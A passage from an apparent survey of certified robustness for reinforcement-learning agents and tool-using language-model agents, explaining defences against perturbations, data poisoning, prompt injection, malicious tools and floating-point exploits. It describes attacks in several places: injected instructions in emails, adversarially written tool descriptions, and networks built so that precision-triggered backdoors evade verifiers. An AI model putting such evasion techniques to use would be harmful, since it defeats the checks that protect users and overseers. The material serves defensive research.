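Mu and colleagues also report higher guarantees than policy smoothing for Euclidean perturbations, especially in the road-crossing game Freeway. This is hard to accept as a general advantage, because for any distribution of total rewards, there is a one-step game with the same distribution in which the reward falls as the first noisy number rises. A shift of length B then lowers the average reward exactly to the policy-smoothing bound. A method that uses only the noisy agent's rewards can't distinguish this game from the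 real one, so it can't soundly guarantee more than that bound.

Some of the reported difference may come from how the two methods allow for sampling error. The proof in *ReCePS* that its bound is at least as tight also contains a mistake. It treats the probabilities of exceeding successive reward thresholds as weights that add up to 1, although the probability of exceeding the lowest threshold is already 1.

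The paper's extension to perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute values adds little either. Policy smoothing already covers these, as any Euclidean certificate does. For p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a sum of 0.25, policy smoothing guarantees 0.78, while a bound based on total variation distance, which ReCePS uses here, gives 0.70.

A more useful extension covers an adversary who changes a limited number of actions. The agent randomises its actions instead of its observations. Suppose there are two actions and the agent takes the worse one a fifth of the time. An adversary who forces one action can then make any course of events at most five times as likely. A failure rate of 5 per cent can therefore rise to at most 25 per cent, but with two forced actions the bound is 125 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Mu and colleagues use a more refined measure, Rényi divergence, and obtain useful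 bounds in Cartpole.

The policy-smoothing bound holds for any policy that acts on noisy observations, so designers can improve the policy without a new proof. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the training objective. Earlier methods trained agents with noise, and CAMP adds a term that widens the gap between the values of the network's two best actions, which makes the choice harder to overturn. Adding this term directly to ordinary training inflated the network's value estimates, so CAMP trains a second network in the usual way and trains the first to imitate its choices.

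In a version of Cartpole where the agent sees five frames at a time, CAMP doubled the certified reward at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1. In Highway, a driving simulator, it also did much better than training with noise alone, but its gains in Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most environments, for example 27.9 GPU-hours instead of 12.7 for Pong.

Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, however, the smallest gap between the two best actions rose only from 0 to at most 0.0002, so the agents still reached states where the two actions looked almost equally good. A certificate for total reward can still hold when an agent passes through such states, although a certificate for every single action would fail there.

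| Method | What it certifies | Limit on the adversary | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | Single actions, total reward | Euclidean length at each step | Cartpole, Highway, Pong, Freeway |
| Policy smoothing | Total reward | Euclidean length over the episode | Cartpole, Mountain Car, Pong, Freeway |
| ReCePS | Total reward | Euclidean length, sum of absolute changes, or number of changed actions over the episode | Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway |
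| CAMP | Total reward, through policy smoothing | Euclidean length over the episode | Cartpole, Highway, Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist |

### What the noise costs

A policy-smoothing certificate applies only to the noisy policy. If an operator switches off the noise after deployment, for example to make a vehicle drive more smoothly, the certificate no longer holds.

Adding noise can also make an agent worse. Without noise, the robot in the corridor, which goes left if the sign reads positive, withstands every error below 1. With noise of σ = 0.5, it picks the correct door only 97.7 per cent of the time when there is no adversary, and 84 per cent of the time if an adversary shifts the reading by 0.5. The simple rule was already robust, so the noise only makes this robot worse. Noise is more useful when the policy is a large network that nobody can analyse directly.

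More noise lowers B/σ but usually lowers p too. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the certified reward starts well below what the same agent earns without noise and falls rapidly towards zero as the budget grows.

The value of p is also an estimate. With 10,000 episodes, each measured frequency is within 0.014 of the true value at 95 per cent confidence, by a standard inequality that covers all reward thresholds at once. A measured success rate of 0.9 must then be treated as 0.886, which lowers the guarantee for B = σ = 0.5 from 0.61 to 0.58. With only 100 episodes, the margin is 0.14 and the guarantee is 0.39. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, 10,000 one-point games of Pong took a little over an hour, and 10,000 full games would take 11 to 13 hours. Running as many episodes on a physical robot might take months.

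Certifying a lower failure rate takes far more data. If the designers want to prove that failures stay below one in a thousand when B equals σ, the failure rate without an adversary must be about one in 46,000 or less. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 139,000 episodes with no failures. The certificate limits only how often the agent fails, so any particular episode could still fail.

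When an adversary changes every input by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change grows with the number of inputs. A frame in the Atari experiments has 84 × 84 pixels. If each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing every pixel by one step has a length of 84/255, or 0.33. CAMP's clearest gains in Pong were for budgets between 0.04 and 0.25 over the whole game. Even with the largest of these budgets, an adversary can change one pixel by a quarter of its range but cannot brighten every pixel in a single frame by one step.

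In general, a budget B covers a change of at most B/√d to each of d numbers. The same problem arises, less severely, for every ℓp norm with p between 2 and infinity. Wang and colleagues cite work that identified this limit for high-dimensional inputs and work that tries to reduce it.

### Votes against corrupted training data

Adding noise to observations does not protect an agent if someone has corrupted its training data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. The adversary may add, delete or replace episodes, and the replacements can contain anything.

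The method has three steps:

1. Divide the recordings into separate parts. A fixed formula assigns each recording according to its own contents, so that adding or deleting one doesn't move any of the others.
2. Train one policy on each part, without sharing anything between them.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

A corrupted recording can affect only the policy trained on its part. At worst, that policy switches its vote from the winning action to the runner-up, which narrows the margin between them by two votes. The winning action therefore stays the same when K parts are altered if the margin exceeds 2K.

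Suppose 50 policies vote 34 to 16 for braking. Altering eight parts can't change the action, because the vote would still be at least 26 to 24, but altering nine could produce a tie. Adding or deleting a recording alters one part, but replacing one can alter two, since the new recording may belong to a different part. The agent will therefore still brake after up to eight additions or deletions, or up to four replacements.

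The designers usually have only the possibly corrupted data, but the certificate still applies. If the clean data differs from theirs by at most eight additions or deletions, the same count shows that training on the clean data would also have led the agent to brake. The certificate requires no repeated episodes and has no confidence level, but it assumes that training on an unchanged part of the data always produces the same policy, and it doesn't show that braking is right.

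Splitting the recordings into more parts gives more votes but leaves less data for each policy. With 10,000 recordings and 50 parts, each policy learns from about 200 recordings. Even a unanimous vote tolerates only 24 additions or deletions, or 0.24 per cent of the data.

The vote may be close in the states that matter most. Wu and colleagues therefore also add up the votes from the most recent states, assuming that good actions change little from one step to the next. Suppose the same action led by 22 votes two steps ago, by 18 one step ago and by 2 now. If only the current vote counted, a single altered part could produce a tie. The three margins add up to 42, and each altered part can reduce this total by at most 6, so the combined vote withstands six altered parts. However, the agent may react late when the right action changes suddenly. Another version chooses how many recent states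 to count at each step, up to a maximum, to maximize the average margin.

Wu and colleagues tested three environments and three training algorithms and found that adding up votes over time could improve the certificates considerably. Unlike a budget for observations, the adversary's K changes don't run out during the episode, because the same corrupted policies vote at every step. A single narrow margin may therefore be enough to divert the agent into states where its votes have no certificate.

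To bound the total reward, COPA works out which actions K changes could produce in each state and searches for the sequence with the lowest reward. When the agent uses only the votes on the current state, this gives the best bound obtainable from those votes. When the agent adds up votes over a fixed number of states, finding the best bound is NP-complete. COPA then includes some actions that the adversary could not cause, so its bound is sound but may be lower than necessary.

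## Guarantees for language-model agents that use tools

A language model is a neural network that reads text and writes a continuation. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the tool calls the model writes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and adds each result to the text the model reads next. Most certificates in the previous sections treat the agent's observations as lists of numbers and cover only changes whose length (norm) is below a limit. Such a limit suits text poorly because it allows some changes that should be ruled out and omits others that a certificate should cover.

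### What counts as a small change to a text

Deleting one word, "not", from the instruction "Do not pay the attached invoice" reverses its meaning. "Please leave this bill unpaid" asks for the same thing as the original instruction but shares no words with it.

An adversary who may delete any single word can therefore recreate the robot's problem at the two doors. If the adversary deletes "not" from "Do not pay the attached invoice", the agent reads the same message as it would from a user who wrote "Do pay the attached invoice", and no agent can be right in both cases. Yet one-word edits include almost none of the rewordings that an agent should withstand. Measuring distance between a model's word vectors doesn't help much, because words with opposite meanings, such as "accept" and "reject", occur in similar sentences and often have similar vectors.

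Researchers instead restrict the changes to what an adversary or a fault could plausibly alter. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read text.)

| What may change | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a request | At most d added or deleted | Twenty stray tokens follow the request |
| Words in a request | Substitutes from a fixed list | "Invoice" becomes "bill" |
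| Tool descriptions | At most k new tools in a catalogue | A new tool claims to be the official calendar |
| Tool returns | One wrong label and a small numerical error | A risk score carries the name of the wrong check |
| Untrusted documents | Any content, but only in marked places | An email contains instructions for the agent |

Even a substitution list can produce a large class. If ten words in a sentence have five synonyms each, the sentence has about 60 million versions. Instead of checking each one, verifiers can enclose the vectors of all permitted words in a box and propagate bounds through the network, as they do for sensor errors. But a synonym list does not cover text that somebody adds.

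### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved an early guarantee against added text. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter, which is a second model that labels a request harmful or safe. To protect against up to d tokens at the end of a request, it takes three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole request.
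2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the request if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If an adversary has added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the procedure refuses whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The filter's accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as its accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. On a standard set of such requests, the accuracy was 92 per cent for a filter based on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and 100 per cent for a smaller classifier trained for the purpose.

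The number of times the filter must run depends on where the extra tokens may be. With d = 20, erasing from the end takes 21 runs. For a text of 100 tokens, it takes about 2,000 runs if the extra tokens may form one block anywhere in the text, and more than 10²⁰ if they may be scattered. Even with d = 3, the scattered case takes 166,751 runs.

Checking more versions of a request also raises the chance of refusing a harmless one. For example, erasing the end of "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" can leave "How do I shoot a", which a filter could mistake for a harmful request. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the two filters classified 97 and 98 per cent of safe requests correctly, but this accuracy was measured rather than guaranteed.

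Erase-and-check does not cover deletions or substitutions, because erasing tokens can't restore a word that was deleted or replaced. It also certifies only that the filter refuses certain requests, so an agent can still do harm while carrying out a benign one.

### Measuring tool choice under attack

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, study agents that choose tools from an open catalogue, where anyone can publish a tool. A search program picks the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request, and the language model chooses among those. The model can't inspect a tool's code, so it relies on the description. An adversary can add up to k tools to the catalogue but cannot alter the existing tools, the search program or the model.

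No one can check every possible description, so their framework, ToolCert, estimates a success rate from repeated trials:

1. Draw a request at random, with random wording.
2. Let a second language model write k misleading tools, observe the agent's choice and rewrite them, for up to R rounds.
3. Count the trial as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round.

ToolCert uses the share of successes to compute a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, and reports the interval's lower end as the certificate. If an agent succeeded in 28 of 100 trials, the interval would run from 0.19 to 0.38. A thousand trials of ten rounds each can require 10,000 choices by the agent and 10,000 new sets of tools.

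In tests with a catalogue of 300 tools, the certified accuracy of four models fell close to zero within ten rounds. In another comparison, accuracy fell from 0.91 without an attack to 0.28 under attack. It rose only to 0.44 when Yeon and colleagues made sure that a suitable tool was always among the ten tools, so both the search program and the model contributed to the errors. The four models date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to current agents.

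Part of the drop comes from the scoring. An agent that chooses correctly with probability 0.8 in each of ten independent rounds passes only 11 per cent of trials.

The result holds only for Yeon and colleagues' own way of generating tools, although they call it a guarantee on worst-case performance. Like any score under a known attack, it gives only an upper bound on true worst-case performance, so the upper end of the interval, 0.38 in the example, is more useful here than the lower end.

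### Keeping instructions and data apart

Attackers have repeatedly used text in emails, web pages and other documents to take control of agents, and defences that try to recognise such text give no guarantee against new variants. Information-flow control assumes that the model may be fooled and limits what can happen if it is.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. One model, the planner, calls the tools but does not read untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The planner refers to a document by a name, so it can pass the document on without reading it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use this pattern.

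In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed, the plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs it, labels each value by its origin and checks every tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the restricted language keeps Python features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

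Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, such as the list of people who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text based on both. Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks two rules:

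- A call with serious consequences may depend only on trusted data.
- A call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of the latest three emails. If the planner read the emails, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted, and the first rule would block the message. FIDES instead stores the emails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, and the planner has it sent to the recipient the user named. A policy can require that the recipient be trusted but allow untrusted content in the message.

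No text in the emails can then change the recipient, but an email can still make the summary false because the quarantined model reads the emails.

Some tasks need an answer from an untrusted document before the planner can continue. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no, and the policy may then treat the answer as trusted. This limits the document's influence to one bit. But if the question is whether to pay an invoice, a fraudster who controls that bit can still get the invoice paid.

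### What information-flow control proves

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that if two data stores differ only in confidential entries, any fixed sequence of calls that the agent is allowed to make leaves the same public entries in both.

This does not cover what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads a confidential calendar and requests a public weather report only when its user is about to fly. Even if the request has no arguments, the owner of the weather service can infer the flight from it. Ten such yes-or-no choices could distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

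A stronger property, noninterference, would also rule this out. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because the agent could hardly write any public data after a call that may read confidential data. *GIF* (2026) adds that any token may slightly affect every later one inside a language model, so it measures how much information flows instead of requiring that none does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) nevertheless proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for every agent written in its own small programming language. The proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

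The guarantee for FIDES also assumes that the user, the planner's model, the tool descriptions and the tools can be trusted. Somebody has to label the data correctly and write the policies, and the proof treats the model as a deterministic function. Newer systems store more detail about permissions than a label can hold. *SPA* (2026) points out that their guarantees depend on correct and complete policies for each tool.

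Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in it. Its extra components reduced task success by 6.3 per cent compared with a basic planner when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used o1.

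The loss is greatest for tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text, such as "do whatever is on my to-do list for today". Once the planner has read an untrusted list, its context remains untrusted, and the agent may be unable to finish. *APPA* (2026) addresses this problem with rules for recovering when a check fails. Under its policies, agents completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected episodes. If those episodes were independent and typical of later use, the true attack success rate would be below 0.23 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This statistical bound applies to the attacks in the test, whereas a proof about labels covers any text.

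### Certificates from logged behaviour

Harm can also come from a sequence of calls, such as when an agent gets write access and then overwrites a file before anyone has confirmed the change. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm before its task ends.

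One approach first replaces the conversation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write access" and "the user has confirmed". Each combination of answers is a state, so four facts give at most 16 states. An engineer marks some states as unsafe and lists which states each type of call could lead to. One call, HALT, hands the task to a person and is always safe. Logs of earlier episodes then provide estimates of the transition probabilities.

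Each estimate gets an uncertainty set. The absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities may add up to at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) )

where n is the number of observations, k the number of possible next states and R the number of state–call pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets contain the true values. With two outcomes, 100 pairs and 1,000 observations of each, half of β is the total-variation radius of 0.064 calculated earlier. If 1 per cent of the logged calls led to harm, the calculation would allow for 7.4 per cent, and ten such calls in a row would have a worst-case risk of 54 per cent.

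Ordinary confidence formulas assume that the number of observations doesn't depend on the results. Logs violate this assumption when, for example, an agent repeats a call until it works. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number of observations, n, for each pair before anyone looks at the logs, and use only the first n. If a pair has fewer than n, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list.

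A *shield* specifies which calls the runtime permits in each state. Robust dynamic programming, with risk in place of reward, gives the highest possible risk over the remaining steps. The calculation assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call, so the bound holds for any model behind the shield. To build the shield, an algorithm starts with every call permitted and forbids calls one at a time until the bound meets a chosen limit. It prioritizes calls whose removal reduces risk the most for the least loss of usefulness. This takes a few seconds on one processor core.

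### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first used a 7-by-7 grid with an unsafe block in the middle, where the exact risk is known. From 12,000 logged episodes and with a limit of 0.10, they obtained a certificate of 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, so the certificate was sound but about eight times the true value. In 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certificate. The shield forbade 50.5 per cent of state–call pairs, compared with 25.5 per cent if it could have used the surplus observations instead of discarding them.

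The second test used a simulated file system. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful agent and contained no harmful sequence. One shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent behind it caused harm every time. The robust shield forbade four of the 96 pairs. With it in place, the same adversary never caused harm, and the careful agent still succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes. The robust shield also certified a risk of 0.00, correctly, which suggests that its guarantee depended mostly on the engineer's lists of possible outcomes. If a list omits an outcome that can occur, the guarantee fails.

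The same shield then ran with a scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small language models. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent without the shield, and none of the 1,050 episodes with it were unsafe. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, completed 55.3 per cent of tasks with or without the shield. The shield raised the completion rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because the model went back to get the missing confirmation after the runtime had blocked a call. The smallest model never completed a task at its more predictable setting, but it always stopped safely.

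All these guarantees make a Markov assumption, which means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current facts and the call, not on the rest of the conversation. The type of call must also record every detail that matters, such as the folder. If the rest of the conversation can still change the next-state probabilities by a total of up to η at each step, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With ten steps, η = 0.01 adds up to 0.05, which was the whole risk limit in the file-system test.

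Baheri and Wei checked whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as on the current state and call. They found no sign of this dependence in 160 state–call pairs on the grid or 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact "the user has confirmed", the test detected it in four of seven pairs. The test can therefore reveal a bad set of facts, but it can't show that a set is sufficient, because it covers only pairs that appear often in the logs and only one kind of dependence on the past.

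### Uncertain tool returns

A tool may also return wrong information without any attack. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measured how such faults change an agent's preferred action. After one type of fault, 16 of the 28 changes were to tools that read the data again, which is a sensible reaction. After another type, nine of the 15 changes were to a tool that writes data, and none were to a checking tool.

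*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies single decisions against such faults. Suppose a bank's agent receives a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check and proposes to approve a transaction. The limit for approval is 0.60 for a credit check and 0.52 for a sanctions check. The score may be wrong by up to 0.10, and the record may name the wrong check.

| Fault | Highest score | Limit | Result |
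|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Wrong check | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

The transaction would pass separate certificates for the two faults because neither covers both faults at once, just as certificates for two types of image change need not cover their combination. In this example, that happens for every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. CAGE goes through all the permitted labels, usually between eight and 18, and certifies the whole range of scores for each. Here it refuses approval and sends the case to a person.

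Delattre and colleagues tested records based on real card transactions, 6,032 of which were safe as observed but unsafe under some permitted fault. A gate that applied the exact policy to the observed record allowed all 6,032, a language model with 32 billion parameters allowed 92 per cent, and the exact version of CAGE allowed none. On ordinary card traffic, the exact version of CAGE approved 57 per cent of decisions without involving a person. Versions that learn the policy from examples approved between 2 and 14 per cent across two data sets. Their certificates apply only to the learned policy, which may be wrong.

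The certificate covers one decision and holds only if faults stay within the stated limits. For repeated transactions on the same card, the score could drift by more than 0.10 after about ten seconds. As Delattre and colleagues allowed older records, the share of wrong approvals in the whole system rose from 1.8 to 7.1 per cent. All of these wrong approvals occurred outside the certified limits.

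### What the runtime must remember

A model's proposals depend on the conversation so far. One can simplify a certificate by ignoring this history and assuming that, in each state, the model may propose anything it could propose there after any history. This assumption covers every proposal the model could make, but Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* that it can make certification impossible.

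Their smallest example has two safe states and two histories, and the runtime can only carry out what the model proposes. Suppose "reset" is harmless in a test database but ruins a live one, while "migrate" is harmless in the live database but ruins the test one. The model always proposes "reset" after one history and "migrate" after the other. If the runtime knows the history, it can certify "reset" in the test database and "migrate" in the live one. If it doesn't, either proposal could occur in either database, so it can certify neither.

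The runtime can discard the history without weakening the guarantee exactly when, for every state in the certified region and every proposal, at least one response is safe after every history that could have led to that proposal. The proposal itself can supply missing information. For example, if the runtime cannot tell which of two servers is in use, but the model proposes a different call for each, the runtime can infer the right response from the proposal.

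Two of the example's four combinations of state and history are unsafe, so a runtime without access to the history is right to refuse. The loss occurs only if the runtime has no other response. If it could always halt safely, as in Baheri and Wei's system, discarding the history would reduce the number of completed tasks but not safety.

Zhong and Zhu observed this kind of safe stalling in experiments with a language model. In 428 of 450 episodes, the model's proposals stayed within the set that the certificate assumed. With full information and control, the runtime completed and verified all 428 tasks. Without data on which server was in use, it caused no violations but completed no tasks. The guarantee does not cover the other 22 episodes, because the model made a proposal outside the assumed set.

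### Limits on decisions and limits on actions

The methods differ in whether they bound the agent's decisions or only the effects of its actions, and in what happens when an operator installs a new model.

| Method | What it bounds | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | The filter's decision to refuse a harmful request | Still valid with the same filter |
| ToolCert | The agent's rate of correct tool choices under one attack | Repeat the trials |
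| CaMeL, FIDES | Which data can influence or enter a tool call | Still valid if the planner's model is trustworthy |
| Shield from logs | The probability of listed irreversible harms | Still valid in the same environment |
| CAGE | Whether one proposed action may go ahead | Still valid with the same policy and fault limits |
| Runtime with history | Whether the runtime can stay safe and finish | Check which proposals the new model makes |

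Only ToolCert assesses the agent's own choices, and its bound holds for a single attack. The limits on actions are stronger because they apply to code that a verifier can analyse, but an agent that always halts also satisfies them. They also permit any mistake that nobody classed as harmful, such as sending a false summary to the right person.

A runtime can combine several limits. Delattre and colleagues found that CaMeL and CAGE each block a case that the other allows. CaMeL can block a payment whose recipient came from an untrusted email, but CAGE allows it because it does not inspect the email. If the recipient came from the user but the risk score is out of date, CAGE can block the payment, while CaMeL allows it because all the data came from a permitted source.

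## What a certificate leaves uncovered in deployment

A certificate proves that performance stays above the bound if four conditions hold: the changes that occur belong to the perturbation class, the environment behaves as modelled, the specification captures the harm, and the deployed program computes what the verifier analysed. The proof can't establish any of these conditions. If one is false, the agent may still perform well, but the certificate is no longer a reason to expect it.

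### Changes and environments outside the proof

A change that looks tiny to a person can lie far outside the perturbation class that a certificate covers. Suppose the left half of an 84-by-84-pixel frame is black and the right half is white. If the camera turns slightly and the edge moves by one pixel, 84 pixels change from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of √84, or about 9.2. By comparison, the clearest gains in certified reward in Pong came at budgets of 0.25 or less for a whole game. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that certificates for norm-bounded changes are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Designers can also certify an agent against rotations and shifts, but only if they anticipate them.

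A wrong environment model can do as much damage. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second, and its proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, a gap of 12 metres is safe, because they stop 2 metres apart. But if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the gap must exceed 18 metres.

Deployment can make an assumption false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the record then no longer predicts the risk. A proof has the same weakness. If drivers learn that the car always gives way and start to cut in 5 metres ahead of it, the 12-metre gap that the proof assumes no longer exists.

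### Harms that the specification omits

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) certified that a small wheeled robot, which follows its operator, never drives forward when an object in front of it is less than 20 centimetres away. The robot's laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions, and a neural network chooses one of seven commands: stay, three ways of driving forward and three ways of reversing.

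A robot that reverses into a person behind it satisfies this rule, and so does one that never moves. More rules would help only against harms that somebody foresees. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification that closely matches what its writers intended. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a distribution over them. A learned specification can still be wrong if the people who supply the examples all make the same mistake.

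### Rounding and hardware

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, while the same calculation in double precision gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in either format.

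*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point errors can make MIPVerify, a complete verifier, issue false certificates. Jia and Rinard darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it and found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake. They then altered the pixels at random by up to two ten-millionths of their range. The network misclassified the result in 82 of 320 cases, even though the verifier had certified the image. The cases combined 64 images with five ways of running the network, and all five produced false certificates.

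The verifier could only just certify these images. An incomplete verifier's bounds are usually too loose to certify such borderline cases. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones.

Slack makes false certificates rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic to compare the winning class's lead with a Lipschitz bound. It found false certificates on three networks, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search of ordinary test images found none.

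An attacker who supplies the network's weights can do far more. Murray added a million to the input of every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing, so the certifier's results stay nearly the same. But in single precision, numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, and the rounding errors in the output grow roughly a millionfold. The altered network still classified 98.3 per cent of digits correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates (7.9 per cent) were false.

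Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. They hid sums like the one above inside a digit classifier and used the results to change its answers. One network classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Every verifier they tested missed a backdoor of this kind when a precision other than the verifier's own triggered it.

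Another network from Szász and colleagues gave different results depending on the order of operations. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, it was right 98.11 per cent of the time when it processed ten images at once and 0.11 per cent of the time when it processed them singly. All the verifiers detected this fault, but none detected a harder version, which did not appear in any of the eight environments tried, although other orders of operations would trigger it.

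Rounding therefore seems a minor risk at ordinary radii and in single precision for designers who trained the network themselves, but it is a serious risk for anyone who relies on a certificate to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

Murray's remedy is to calculate the most that rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the permitted region and subtract that amount from the lead. For digits, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified falls only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. For CIFAR-10, it falls from 36.0 to 17.0 per cent, or to 27.5 per cent if the designer tightens the bound with measurements in double precision. With 16-bit numbers, the method certifies nothing. The theory has machine-checked proofs, but it doesn't cover the special arithmetic of some chips, and the program that issues the certificates has no such proofs.

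Another option is to keep the deployment environment fixed. Interval bounds remain valid if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. The operator must then treat a new graphics card or a different batch size as a new network. Jia and Rinard also suggest networks that use only a coarse grid of values, so that the program can round away small errors before they accumulate.

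### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, even if the certificate is computed correctly. A classifier's certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on all of them.

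A certified classification can still be wrong. In Murray's results for CIFAR-10, before any allowance for rounding, the certifier approved about 46 per cent of the test images, but only 36 per cent were both certified and correctly classified. More than one in five of the certified images were therefore misclassified.

An attacked input can have a certificate too. Suppose someone alters a camera image by a distance of 0.6, so that a car classifies a blocked road as clear. The altered image may have a certificate with a radius of 0.4, just as a genuine image of a clear road might. An attacker who can see the radii also learns where no attack can succeed and can avoid searching there. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

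The radius still rules out small attacks. If the altered image has a radius of 0.4, every image within 0.4 of it gets the same label. That includes the original if the attacker changed it by at most 0.4, so an attack within that limit can't have changed the decision. The attack in the example succeeded because it exceeded the limit. The operator needs evidence that real attackers stay within it, and the certificate can't provide that.

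A certificate that shows only that an agent's action stays the same does not show that the action is correct. This is less of a problem with certificates for total reward, because an agent that reliably chooses badly earns little, so its guaranteed reward is also low.

Cullen and colleagues also discuss the replies that partial protection is better than none and that certificates are, for now, a tool for specialists, who can understand their limits. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other defences. This could happen, but they support the claim mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, and present no study of people who use certificates.

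Their practical complaints are more convincing. Researchers test mostly on a few standard image sets and rarely compare computing costs across kinds of method. They also report radii that mean little to a user who doesn't know how far apart typical inputs are.

### What robust training costs

An agent can also become easier to certify and worse at its job. Lechner and colleagues trained four versions of the network that steers their robot, three of them with interval bounds to enforce the rule about driving forward. They tested each version in seven scenarios, such as following the operator around boxes or down a narrow hallway.

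| When the network must not drive forward | Correct commands on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No certified rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring readings are below 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One reading is below 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One reading is below 20 cm, and the others may reach 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the version without a certified rule completed every scenario, but an altered scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The certified versions were immune to this. At the two less strict levels, they failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers.

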